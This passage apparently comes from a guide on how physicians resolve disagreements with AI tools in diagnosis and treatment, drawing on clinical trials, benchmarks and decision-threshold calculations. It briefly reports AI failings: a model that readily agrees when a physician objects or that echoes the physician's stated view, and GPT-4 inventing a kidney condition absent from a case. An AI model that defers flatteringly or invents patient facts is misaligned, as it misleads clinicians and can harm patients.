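As with a general warning, the effect of seeing the AI's answer immediately may also depend on how often the AI is right in disagreements. Suppose it makes physicians 12 percentage points more likely to adopt both right and wrong advice. If the AI is right in 75 of 100 disagreements, they correct nine more mistakes and give up three more right answers. If it is right in only 25, they correct three more mistakes and give up nine more right answers. A pooled average from studies with accurate AI would then favour simultaneous use even if physicians became worse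 at rejecting its errors.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined an AI with no overall accuracy advantage over radiologists. Either the AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist made the final decision. The AI detected about as many cancers as the human first readers (85.2% versus 84.3%) but was less accurate when there was no cancer (79.5% versus 84.5%). The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Even so, unadjusted final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, because the AI gave them more errors to catch.

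These results support looking at the AI's answer early if the tool has a good local record when it disagrees with physicians. Physicians have more reason to commit to their own answer first if the tool is untested or the decision could cause irreversible harm. There is little evidence on which order is better for patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' outcomes.

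### Timing as a design choice

Physicians don't control the order when software displays its output unprompted. Tad Brunyé, Stephen Mitroff and Joann Elmore address this in *Artificial intelligence and computer-aided diagnosis in diagnostic decisions* (2025), which poses five questions for researchers and developers. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* summarises them:

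- What type and format of information should the AI present?
- Should it appear immediately, after the physician's initial review, or when he switches it on?
- How does the system show how it reaches its decisions?
- How does it affect bias and complacency?
- What are the risks of relying on it for years?

The questions are meant to guide research and design, so they don't tell a physician what to do for a particular patient. But a hospital could use the second question when it sets up a tool. For high-risk decisions, it might hide the AI's answer until the physician has entered their own, and for routine decisions, show it immediately.

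Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, advise a physician to summarise the patient's problem independently before consulting AI on a high-risk decision. He should then ask the AI for several possible diagnoses and for the data that contradict his leading idea. They expect AI to help most when a diagnosis is uncertain, a case is complex or a patient unexpectedly gets worse. They state that nobody has yet validated these principles.

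A simple calculation supports the advice to consult the AI mainly in difficult cases. Suppose a physician is right about 98% of routine cases, an AI is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 routine cases, the AI would correct the physician 18 times and wrongly contradict him 98 times. In 1,000 difficult cases, where the physician might be right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, it would correct him 300 times and wrongly contradict him 150 times. Routine consultation can still be worthwhile if missing one of those 18 errors would be disastrous and a quick test would expose most of the false alarms.

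### What agreement is worth

Physicians will naturally feel more confident when the AI gives the same answer they did. How much more confident they should be depends on whether they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the physician from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, and the AI, which is right 90% of the time, each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a clot. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% of cases (20% of 10%). The first column of figures shows this case for 1,000 patients. In the second, they are just as accurate, but both are wrong in 8% of cases. In the third, the physician has told the AI his opinion, and the AI repeats it in 30% of cases and judges the rest independently.

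| Of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Shared errors | AI sometimes repeats the physician's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 | 744 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Only the physician right | 80 | 20 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 | 74 |
| Agreements that are right | 97% | 91% | 91% |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 69% | 86% | 69% |

When the physician and the AI agree, they are wrong 3% of the time if their errors are independent and 9% of the time if they share errors. The 9% rate may be too high if the next step is a blood thinner for someone with a recent ulcer. Shared errors also make the AI's disagreements more informative. The physician also makes most of the AI's mistakes, so when the AI contradicts him, it is usually right.

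The third column shows that when the physician shares his view, the AI corrects 126 of his mistakes instead of 180. He has no way of noticing the other 54 and may even feel reassured about them.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses the term "false confirmation", from earlier work by Rosenbacke and colleagues, for cases in which the clinician and the AI agree but are both wrong. Such cases are likely when both work from the same incomplete notes. If nobody has recorded that the woman's calf is swollen, neither the LLM nor a physician who relies on the notes will take it into account.

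Réa-Neto and Vieira illustrate a better response with the example of a 74-year-old woman who has been on a ventilator for ten days and whose oxygen level falls. Her team suspects a clot in the lung. The AI's list adds two rarer causes, air and fragments of tumour in the blood vessels. The team looks for evidence of each, finds no recent procedure that could have let air in and no sign of cancer, and keeps its plan to give a blood thinner. The team also notes in her record that the AI's agreement did not count as independent confirmation, because it had used the same information.

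A physician who wants independent confirmation needs information that neither he nor the AI has used, such as a new test or a fresh examination. Getting it is worth the effort mainly when acting on a wrong answer would do serious harm.

The table applies only to questions with two possible answers. When more than two diagnoses are possible, the physician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong.

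### Why the two answers differ

Pozzi and colleagues examine a hypothetical case much like the 71-year-old woman's. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring without treatment. Guidelines don't settle the matter, because small clots may not always need treatment in patients who bleed easily.

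They reject three general solutions. Always deferring to the AI ignores what Dr. Parker has learned from the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners. Letting the physician overrule the AI whenever he thinks it necessary gives him no guidance on when it is necessary. Calling in a second physician takes time, and that physician may recommend a third treatment.

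They argue that the right response depends on the source of the disagreement. The physician and the AI may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or prioritized different values. In practice, it helps to separate differences in evidence into incorrect facts and missing data, because the remedies differ.

| What differs | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The LLM's answer counts a temperature of 37.6 °C as a fever | Check the record, correct the error and ask again |
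| Missing data | The physician has heard crackles in the woman's lungs but hasn't typed this | Add the missing information and reconsider both answers |
| Inference | Her fast pulse counts as a sign of infection for the physician and of a clot in the LLM's answer | Find a test whose result would differ between the two |
| Values | The LLM's advice gives priority to preventing a clot, and the physician's to preventing a bleed | Ask the patient which outcome she most wants to avoid |

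Pozzi and colleagues warn against a standard protocol for every disagreement, since the physician and the AI may both be wrong or each may be partly right. Their warning applies most strongly to a rule that sets in advance whose answer to accept. The steps below don't do that, and a physician should skip any step that doesn't suit the case.

### Working through a disagreement

Suppose the woman's physician thinks she has pneumonia, but the LLM lists a clot as the most likely diagnosis. He should first ask whether the disagreement affects what he does next. If both diagnoses call for the same scan, he can order it and use the result to decide between them.

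When a physician and the LLM disagree, the physician can look for the premise that differs. He can ask the LLM to list the facts it used and the findings for and against each diagnosis, then compare this list with his own. The list may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but he can check each fact against the patient's record.

The fever in the table comes from the trial by Everett and colleagues. A physician noticed that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever, which starts at 100.4 °F (38 °C). When the physician objected, the AI immediately agreed. The objection was right, but a model that tends to agree might also have accepted a wrong one. It is safer for physicians to correct the facts and ask again in a new chat, without saying which answer they prefer.

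Either the physician or the LLM may be missing data. The LLM may lack what the physician heard through his stethoscope, and he may have overlooked an old scan that an LLM with access to the patient's records has used. If their answers still differ once both have the same facts, the disagreement is about inference or values.

**The physician should look for a test that gives different results for the two diagnoses.** D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, is a poor choice here because inflammation from pneumonia can raise it too. For illustration, suppose D-dimer is raised in 95% of patients like her with a clot and 80% of those with pneumonia alone. If the two diagnoses seem equally likely beforehand, a raised result increases the probability of a clot only from 50% to 54%. If a scan is positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 5% of those without, a positive result increases the probability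 from 50% to 95%.

He must also consider the risks of the test. The usual scan for a lung clot uses contrast dye, which may be a concern given her weak kidneys, so he might choose a different scan or start with an ultrasound of her legs. If she could get worse before the result arrives, he needs a temporary plan and should choose the one that would do the least harm if it proved wrong. Finding pneumonia would not rule out a clot, since she could have both.

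No test can settle a disagreement about values. In the case described by Pozzi and colleagues, the AI's recommendation is meant to guard against another clot, while Dr. Parker's is meant to guard against bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of the blood thinner. That is sensible only if a short course is a reasonable treatment in its own right. A compromise chosen because it lies between the two recommendations could expose the patient to bleeding without adequately protecting her from another clot.

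**Asking a colleague.** Pozzi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kempt and Nagel to require a second physician's opinion whenever an AI contradicts the first physician's diagnosis. If the physician's and the AI's errors are independent, as in the first column of the agreement table, 260 of 1,000 patients would need a second opinion. If the colleague is also right 80% of the time and errs independently, following the colleague would give the correct diagnosis in 208 of those 260 cases, compared with 180 for always following the AI.

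But two physicians with similar training will probably find the same cases difficult. If the colleague is right in fewer than 69% of the disputed cases, following the AI would be better. The colleague's view will be more independent if the physician presents the case without revealing either answer. Consulting a colleague only about disagreements also can't help patients when the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

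Réa-Neto and Vieira want the clinician to resolve the disagreement, document it and return to it with the team when the stakes are high. The note can be short, but it should give the reason for the disagreement: "LLM favoured clot, I favoured pneumonia. We differed on the fast pulse. Scan negative. Reconsider if oxygen falls." If physicians record disagreements this way, the hospital can later compare them with patients' outcomes, count how often each tool was right, and replace the assumed 69% with a local figure.

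### When the patient brings the AI's advice

Patients increasingly arrive with an answer from an AI. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes chatbots that combine what patients type with data from wearable devices and any health records they choose to connect. One of its examples is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which began rolling out in January 2026.

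Xie and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with type 2 diabetes whose chatbot suggests more insulin based on glucose sensor readings. The specialist advises against it because the patient has recently had episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the sensor data did not capture. The chatbot lacked this information, but the patient may see the disagreement as a contest between two authorities. Explaining what the chatbot missed is more useful than telling the patient not to trust chatbots.

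Advice that patients get from a chatbot can also influence their physicians. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised experiment in which some physicians saw patients who had access to a chatbot before the consultation. The chatbot's advice leaned away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and clinical decisions shifted the same way. This shift doesn't show whether patients were better off, since extra tests can reveal a missed disease or only add cost and worry.

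According to the 71-year-old woman's printout, her heart tablets are causing her breathlessness and she should consider stopping them. Her physician thinks she has an infection or a clot. Before discussing who is right, he can ask her not to stop any tablets yet, because stopping heart medicines suddenly can be dangerous.

He then asks which chatbot she used, when she used it and what she typed. Xie and colleagues want any such advice to come with the same details about the source and date of the data. Suppose she shows him the conversation on her phone. She told the chatbot that she had felt worse since "the new tablets" but didn't mention her kidneys or her ulcer. The chatbot's answer treated the tablets as a heart medicine, and he assumes the same, but his records show no change to her prescriptions for two years.

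When the physician asks about the new tablets, the patient says they are ibuprofen, which she bought last week for a sore knee. Neither he nor the chatbot had this information. Ibuprofen can make the body retain fluid, which worsens heart failure, and it can harm her kidneys and make an ulcer bleed. The chatbot's advice to stop the heart tablets was wrong, but he learned about the ibuprofen because he asked how it had arrived at that advice.

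The new fact doesn't prove that ibuprofen is causing her breathlessness. He still has to examine her for signs of excess fluid and order tests to distinguish fluid buildup from an infection or a clot. If he is unsure how her medicines interact, he can ask a pharmacist.

A disagreement about values may remain. Perhaps the patient was pleased with the chatbot's advice because her heart tablets make her dizzy and she is afraid of falling. More evidence that the tablets help her heart won't resolve that concern, but a different dose or medicine might.

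In her record, he notes the chatbot's advice, the ibuprofen, and his reasons for continuing the heart tablets. Xie and colleagues, whose proposals are conceptual and untested, recommend matching the amount of documentation to the risk, so a chatbot's tips on sleep would need little or none. They also warn that patients who bring detailed AI summaries may get more of a clinician's attention than those who can't afford the devices or don't know how to use them. Clinicians should ask a breathless patient without a printout the same question about tablets bought without a prescription.

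## From diagnosis to treatment in complex cases

Suppose a scan shows that the 71-year-old woman does have a clot in her lung. The LLM's leading diagnosis was right, and her physician now accepts it, but he still has to decide how to treat her.

### Why a correct diagnosis may not settle the treatment

A blood thinner is the usual treatment, but her recent ulcer, weak kidneys and ibuprofen use all make it riskier. If the clot is small, treating it may do her little good. She may also fear another bleed more than another clot, or the reverse. Any of these facts could change her treatment without changing the diagnosis.

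In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues compare diagnosis to a classification task that often has one right answer, whereas a management decision may have no single right answer. Even watchful waiting carries risks. Their example is a hospital patient with a 2 cm nodule found by chance in the upper lung. The nodule has a high chance of being cancer, but the best next step depends on the patient's circumstances. It might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, a later biopsy where the health system reliably follows patients up, a PET scan for someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure, or repeat scans for someone with a limited life expectancy.

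Two patients with the same disease can also want different things. In an article on NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who both have a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and sexual problems, or be monitored with regular tests and start treatment only if the tumour grows. Parsons cites a study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of prostate cancer within 15 years, whichever option they chose. The cancer was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring.

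Marcus is otherwise healthy, so he could live long enough for the tumour to become dangerous. He can't bear to leave it untreated, and he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, and he has seen radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved. A tool that gave both men the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them, even with a correct diagnosis.

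Parsons argues that AI can present both options with their statistics but lacks information about what a patient has been through or which risks he will accept. That is true of a tool that uses only the medical record, which would list Tomás's heart failure but probably not his friend's radiation treatment. It is less true if the doctor or patient enters this information, so a good tool should prompt them for it.

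### When to treat an uncertain diagnosis

Physicians often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced a method for making this decision in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Their method calculates the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm.

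*The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. U1 is the utility of treating someone who has the disease, and U2 of treating someone who doesn't. U3 is the utility of leaving someone with the disease untreated, and U4 of leaving someone without it untreated. The expected utilities of the two choices are

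Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Don't treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Treating is better when the first line is larger than the second, which means that

p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is the benefit of treating someone with the disease, or B. The difference U4 − U2 is the harm of treating someone without it, or H. The physician should therefore treat when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

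p > H / (H + B)

If H is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The table shows what the physician can expect from treating at different probabilities.

| Probability of disease | Expected benefit (p × 4) | Expected harm ((1 − p) × 1) | Net result of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| 19% | 0.76 | 0.81 | −0.05 |
| 21% | 0.84 | 0.79 | +0.05 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
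| 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | +2.00 |

Suppose a physician estimates the probability at 15% and a well-calibrated AI estimates it at 30%. The disagreement changes the decision, because only the AI's estimate is above the 20% threshold for treatment. If the physician's estimate is 30% and the AI's is 60%, the gap is twice as wide, but both estimates are above the threshold, so the physician can treat without finding out which is closer to the truth.

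A disagreement across the threshold isn't always worth much time either. If the estimates are 19% and 21%, choosing wrongly costs the patient only 0.05 units. If they are 15% and 30% and the AI's is correct, withholding treatment costs 0.5 units, ten times as much. **The disagreements that deserve time are those in which the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold and at least one is far from it.**

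Two estimates of a disease's probability can lead to the same treatment but different tests. A physician who treats a disease at a probability of 30% has a 70% chance of being wrong about the cause of the symptoms, so he should keep looking for other causes. At 95%, he might reasonably stop looking.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, and it varies widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Physicians may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

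The threshold also varies between patients with the same suspected disease. Suppose that for most people with a suspected lung clot, a blood thinner has an H of 1 and a B of 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. The woman's ulcer adds, say, 5 units of bleeding harm whether or not she has a clot, so H rises to 6, B falls to 4, and her threshold becomes 60%. Before her scan, estimates of 30% from her physician and 50% from the LLM would both have been too low to justify treating her, though high enough to justify treating a patient without an ulcer. An AI output that gives only the probability of a clot leaves out how the ulcer changes the harm and benefit of treatment.

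Physicians rarely know H and B precisely. They usually weigh them by intuition, as *How do physicians decide to treat* observes. But a rough range can be enough. If H is 1 and B could be anything from 2 to 9, the threshold lies between 33% and 10%. Estimates of 40% and 60% both favour treatment anywhere in that range. If the estimates are 30% and 60%, the lower one could fall below the threshold, and then the physician needs a better idea of how much the treatment helps.

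### Where the formula fails

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that the formula assumes the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and that the physician has only two possible actions. The woman has several diseases, and her physician has more than two options. He could give her a full or short course of a blood thinner, place a filter in a large vein to catch clots on their way to the lungs, or only monitor her. He could still compare the expected utility of each option, but he would need separate figures for each, and a single threshold could not separate them all.

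The formula adds almost nothing for Marcus and Tomás. Both certainly have cancer, so p is 100% and the rule becomes "treat if B is greater than zero", which doesn't help determine whether it is. For Tomás, B may be negative, because he would suffer the side effects of treatment and might not live long enough to benefit.

The formula also leaves out later decisions. It compares treating now with not treating, but a man who chooses monitoring can still choose treatment next year if the tumour grows. The formula therefore omits the value of waiting, which can bring new information. This value is small if the disease progresses quickly and large if treatment is irreversible, as surgery is.

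The benefit can also depend on the probability. *The threshold model revisited* covers this case too. A large clot, for example, is both easier to detect and more dangerous than a small one, so a finding that raises p may also raise B.

Finally, people can disagree about H and B themselves. Marcus counts relief from worry as a benefit of surgery, but a surgeon who looks only at survival might not. The formula turns each person's values into a threshold, so we can see how much the disagreement matters, but we can't use it to decide whose values to use.

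### What physicians gained from GPT-4

Between November 2023 and April 2024, Goh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI help with management decisions, using GPT-4, which is now an old model. They gave 92 US physicians, about a quarter of them still in training, an hour to work through five written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with conventional resources such as Google, and half had only the conventional resources. New information appeared in stages, as it would in a hospital.

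| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, which tended to earn more points. Adjusting for time and length as well reduced the difference to 3.3 points (0.4 to 6.1). Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model may have helped partly by making physicians pause to think. They could have tested this by including a group who paused to reconsider without AI.

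GPT-4's own average comes from only 25 answers, so the trial can't show whether the physicians improved on its advice or made it worse. Graders also gave points for good suggestions but deducted none for bad ones. In a separate rating, 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it had potential for severe harm, so the higher scores did not come with noticeably safer plans.

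Goh and colleagues published one case in full, and it shows what the scores measure. Four days after gallbladder surgery, a 72-year-old woman has a two-hour episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. The physician must decide whether to recommend a blood thinner. On the scoring sheet, physicians get two points for recommending it, two for considering the patient's preferences or tolerance of risk, and two for using a standard stroke-risk score. One physician decided against the drug because of the recent surgery and lost the first two points, although colleagues might well defend that choice. Scoring sheets are least reliable in cases like this, where experts can reasonably disagree.

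GPT-4's published answer has different weaknesses. It described a definite recommendation as "challenging" without more information about the patient's risk factors. But the case gave her age, diabetes and high blood pressure, and one physician had used these to calculate a stroke-risk score of 4. The answer also based its choice of drug partly on "CKD stage II", a mild kidney disease that the case never mentioned, and omitted the patient's preferences from the factors that should influence the decision. A physician who read only the recommendation would have missed all three problems.

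*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) cautions that written cases can't establish how AI affects actual care. It also warns against concluding that GPT-4 is generally more helpful for management than for diagnosis, because the trials differed in their tasks and scoring.

### Later tests of treatment advice

Most newer studies compare AI with physicians and don't test how physicians perform when they use it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight studies, of which three tested physicians using AI and only Goh's did so for treatment decisions.

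*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) is the only study on the list that follows patients over several visits. The researchers tested AMIE, a Google research system that searches clinical guidelines while it plans a patient's care. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians each questioned patient actors by text chat in 100 three-visit scenarios. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. The ranges cover the three visits.

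| Rated as | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate plan overall | 95–98% | 72–81% |
| Appropriate treatment | 87–94% | 62–71% |
| Sufficiently precise about treatment | 95–96% | 62–67% |

Precision here means naming the drug, dose and duration instead of writing "prescribe an antibiotic". This helps when the plan is right, but it can also make a wrong plan easier to carry out.

The scenarios suited AMIE because Liévin and colleagues based them on UK guidelines and gave each one a definitive answer. The physicians worked in Canada and India and may not have known those guidelines well, although they could consult them. Guidelines are least helpful for patients like the woman with the clot, because the advice for one of her diseases can conflict with the advice for another. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do.

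The researchers also tested AMIE and the physicians on their knowledge of medicines with multiple-choice questions. On the harder ones, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly and the physicians 47.8%, even when both could look up drug information. Neither is accurate enough to decide alone whether two drugs are safe together.

Averages can also hide rare but dangerous advice. The comment in Nature Medicine describes NOHARM, a benchmark that tested 31 LLMs on 100 real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. In up to 22.2% of cases, models gave advice that could cause severe harm. Models that did well on other medical benchmarks were only moderately more likely to be safe on this one.

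### Conditional strategies for lung cancer

Most of these systems produce a plan based on the facts available at the time. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), a system that also states when its plan should change. The researchers call the result a conditional strategy. MCE is meant to help an individual physician think through a case as a team of specialists would.

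MCE receives a summary of the patient's history, test results and diagnosis, but not the treatment doctors chose or what happened afterwards. It first separates known facts from missing and conflicting ones and lists the goals of treatment and the unacceptable risks. It then drafts three distinct treatment paths and two variations, and adds the standard treatment for comparison. For each path, it searches for evidence and works through what might happen next, and it repairs or removes paths with serious flaws. The final report ranks the paths and lists the checks that could change the ranking.

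The published example describes a 68-year-old patient whose cancer may have returned after surgery. The patient has interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs, and needs constant oxygen. Treating the tumour aggressively could destroy the remaining lung function. MCE ranked conservative local radiotherapy first and linked it to several checks, including a tissue sample to confirm the cancer and an assessment of how much treatment the lungs could tolerate.

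| Result of the checks | What MCE proposed |
|---|---|
| They support the plan | Keep local treatment or step it up |
| They contradict it | Switch to gentler radiotherapy for symptoms or to supportive care |
| They leave it uncertain | Keep to the conservative path, delay any stronger treatment and reassess |

A physician who receives only the recommendation "conservative radiotherapy" has to ask the system again when a result comes back. With the conditional version, he already knows what the result would change.

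Wang and colleagues tested MCE with 250 physicians from 98 institutions in an exercise that involved no live patients. Each physician wrote plans for nine cases: three without help, three with reference material retrieved from MCE's knowledge base, and three with MCE's report. Twenty senior specialists had written six requirements for each case without seeing any of the answers. A plan earned 0, 1 or 2 points per requirement. The score is

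100 × (sum of weight × points) / (2 × sum of weights)

Requirements about reassessment had a weight of 2, and all others had a weight of 3. A plan that fully met every requirement would score 100.

| | Average score | Change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 53.4 | – |
| Retrieved reference material | 61.1 | +7.7 |
| MCE's report | 66.3 | +12.9 |

Physicians who had only the reference material achieved about three-fifths of the gain. MCE's report added another 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.9). Its advantage was largest, at 8.6 points, for listing alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing each one. But different software retrieved and assembled the material for the two kinds of help, so the 5.2 points may not come entirely from stating conditions.

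MCE also wrote its own answers in the physicians' format. These answers were shorter than the plans of physicians who had used MCE's report, but scored 19 points higher. The physicians may have overlooked good advice or rejected some of it for sound reasons. Wang and colleagues didn't record which parts of the report each physician read or used, so the results fit both explanations.

The scores are open to doubt. Three LLMs assigned them, and they measure what a plan contains, not whether it would help a patient. They are somewhat related to clinical judgment, since plans that two surgeons found more acceptable tended to score higher. But when the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 texts, the score fell in 20 cases and rose in 15, whereas a reliable measure should have fallen nearly every time. Under the requirements, plans also earn credit for alternatives and fallback plans, which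 MCE was built to produce, so a physician who wrote one sensible plan could score badly.

MCE did worst in testing at fitting its advice to new facts, the feature that matters most for a changing case. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 scenarios, most of them altered versions of existing cases. MCE met all six requirements in only 13. Its advice had at least one clear gap in 12, often in the conditions for a treatment, the order of the steps or the fallback plan, and the remaining 23 needed a clinician's review. All the cases had also played some part in developing or evaluating the system. Nine of the researchers work for Medlinker, which developed MCE, although they didn't help design the scoring or make the clinical assessments.

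### AI Consilium's simulated team

Complex cases often go to a group of specialists, and an LLM can imitate such a group. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested how good these second opinions are. Their benchmark has 300 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They used 110 to calibrate the scoring and 190 to compare eight models.

Each model receives a case description of about 1,000 words without the final diagnosis. It chooses up to five specialist roles, such as neurologist or radiologist, and writes a separate opinion for each. It then combines them into one report, and each role votes to accept the report or asks for changes, for up to five rounds. The final output is either free-form prose or a structured version with possible diagnoses, plans for tests and treatment, safety warnings, unresolved disagreements and a confidence level.

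Another LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to those of six physicians. The next table shows the average score across all eight models for five of the criteria, and the scoring model's average error on a separate set of physician ratings.

| Criterion | Free-form report | Structured report | Scoring error |
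|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent reasoning | 2.82 | 2.82 | 0.89 |
| Management | 2.44 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.35 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |

The structured format's clearest advantage was in management, where the scores are also among the more trustworthy. This criterion covers whether a plan is specific, gives reasons and timing, and states when to revise it. Asking for these things directly seems to help. Safety scores were slightly lower with the structured format, but their scoring error is too large to conclude much from the difference.

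Bokov and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning good reasoning into a well-calibrated conclusion. That may be true, but the evidence is poor because the model that scored the conclusions was less accurate than a constant guess. Its average error was more than 1.5 points, and an evaluator that gave every conclusion 1.5 could never be wrong by more than that.

The simulated discussion contributed little to the treatment plan. The main specialist's structured opinion scored 2.71 for management before any discussion, and the final structured report scored 2.74. Factual accuracy rose more after discussion, from 1.74 to 2.39, although these scores cover different parts of the output and aren't exactly comparable. All the roles accepted the shared report in 97.8% of the runs, but this is weak evidence of quality because one model plays every role and can make the same mistake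 in each.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average for structured reports, at 2.77, and Qwen3-Next-80B had the worst, at 2.20. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of format. Some models may have seen these published cases in training, and the models received each article's title and identifier when they wrote the specialist opinions. The cases are also rarer and harder than those in ordinary practice, and no physician used the reports to treat anyone.

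### What a useful treatment recommendation contains

Together, these studies suggest five things that AI should give a physician facing a complex decision. The table applies them to the woman with the clot.

| Part of the recommendation | What it could contain for her |
|---|---|
| Options | A blood thinner, a filter in a large vein, or monitoring |
| Conditions for each | A blood thinner if her ulcer has healed and her blood count is stable; a filter if she is bleeding; monitoring only if the clot is very small and her leg veins are clear |
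| Absolute benefits and harms | How many of 100 similar patients would have another clot or a serious bleed, with each option |
| Missing facts | Her latest blood count and kidney function, whether the ulcer has healed, whether she has stopped the ibuprofen, and which outcome she most wants to avoid |
| What would change the advice | Black stools or a falling blood count while she takes the blood thinner; a new clot in her leg during monitoring |

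Absolute figures matter because relative ones can mislead. If monitoring doubles a man's risk that his prostate cancer will spread, the risk might rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. Marcus might choose treatment in either case, but another man might accept the smaller increase to avoid incontinence.

Absolute figures also let the physician take the patient's values into account. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a blood thinner, 14 of 100 patients like the woman would have another clot within three months and 3 would bleed seriously. With one, 2 would have a clot and 10 would bleed seriously. Treatment would then prevent 12 clots and cause 7 serious bleeds, so it is worthwhile for her unless she considers a bleed more than 1.7 times as bad as a clot. Her physician can discuss that with her, which he couldn't do if the LLM had only recommended a blood thinner.

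Neither the lung cancer framework nor AI Consilium reliably supplies such figures. Wang and colleagues caution that the numbers MCE uses to rank its options do not estimate benefit or risk for the individual patient. The physician has to take those estimates from trials, which often exclude people with several serious illnesses. When no trial fits, the tool should give a wide range or indicate that no good estimate exists.

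The list of missing facts should come with a list of the facts the tool used. In the atrial fibrillation case, the physician could then have caught GPT-4's errors by seeing the invented kidney disease in the list of facts used and the supposedly missing risk factors in the list of missing facts.

Nobody has tested all five parts together. A physician doesn't need them for every prescription, and they are most useful when the options are close or a mistake would be hard to reverse. They can also be brief, as MCE's short answers showed. For the woman, the core of the advice could fit in a few lines: "Start a blood thinner in hospital if her blood count is stable and the ulcer has healed. If she is bleeding, consider a filter. Stop ibuprofen. Her kidney function is unknown, so check it before choosing the drug. Stop and reassess if her blood count falls."

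## Decision support built into the patient record

Treatment advice is most useful if it reaches the clinician before the patient leaves with a prescription. Building the AI into the patient record is one way to do this. AI Consult works this way at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

The tool's users are clinical officers, not physicians. They study for three years, work under supervision for a year, and then diagnose and treat patients on their own. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in both studies described here. The results may not hold for physicians or for newer models.

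### From a clinician's notes to an alert

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. Penda's patient record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When a clinician finishes typing in one field and moves to another, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

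| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the message |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

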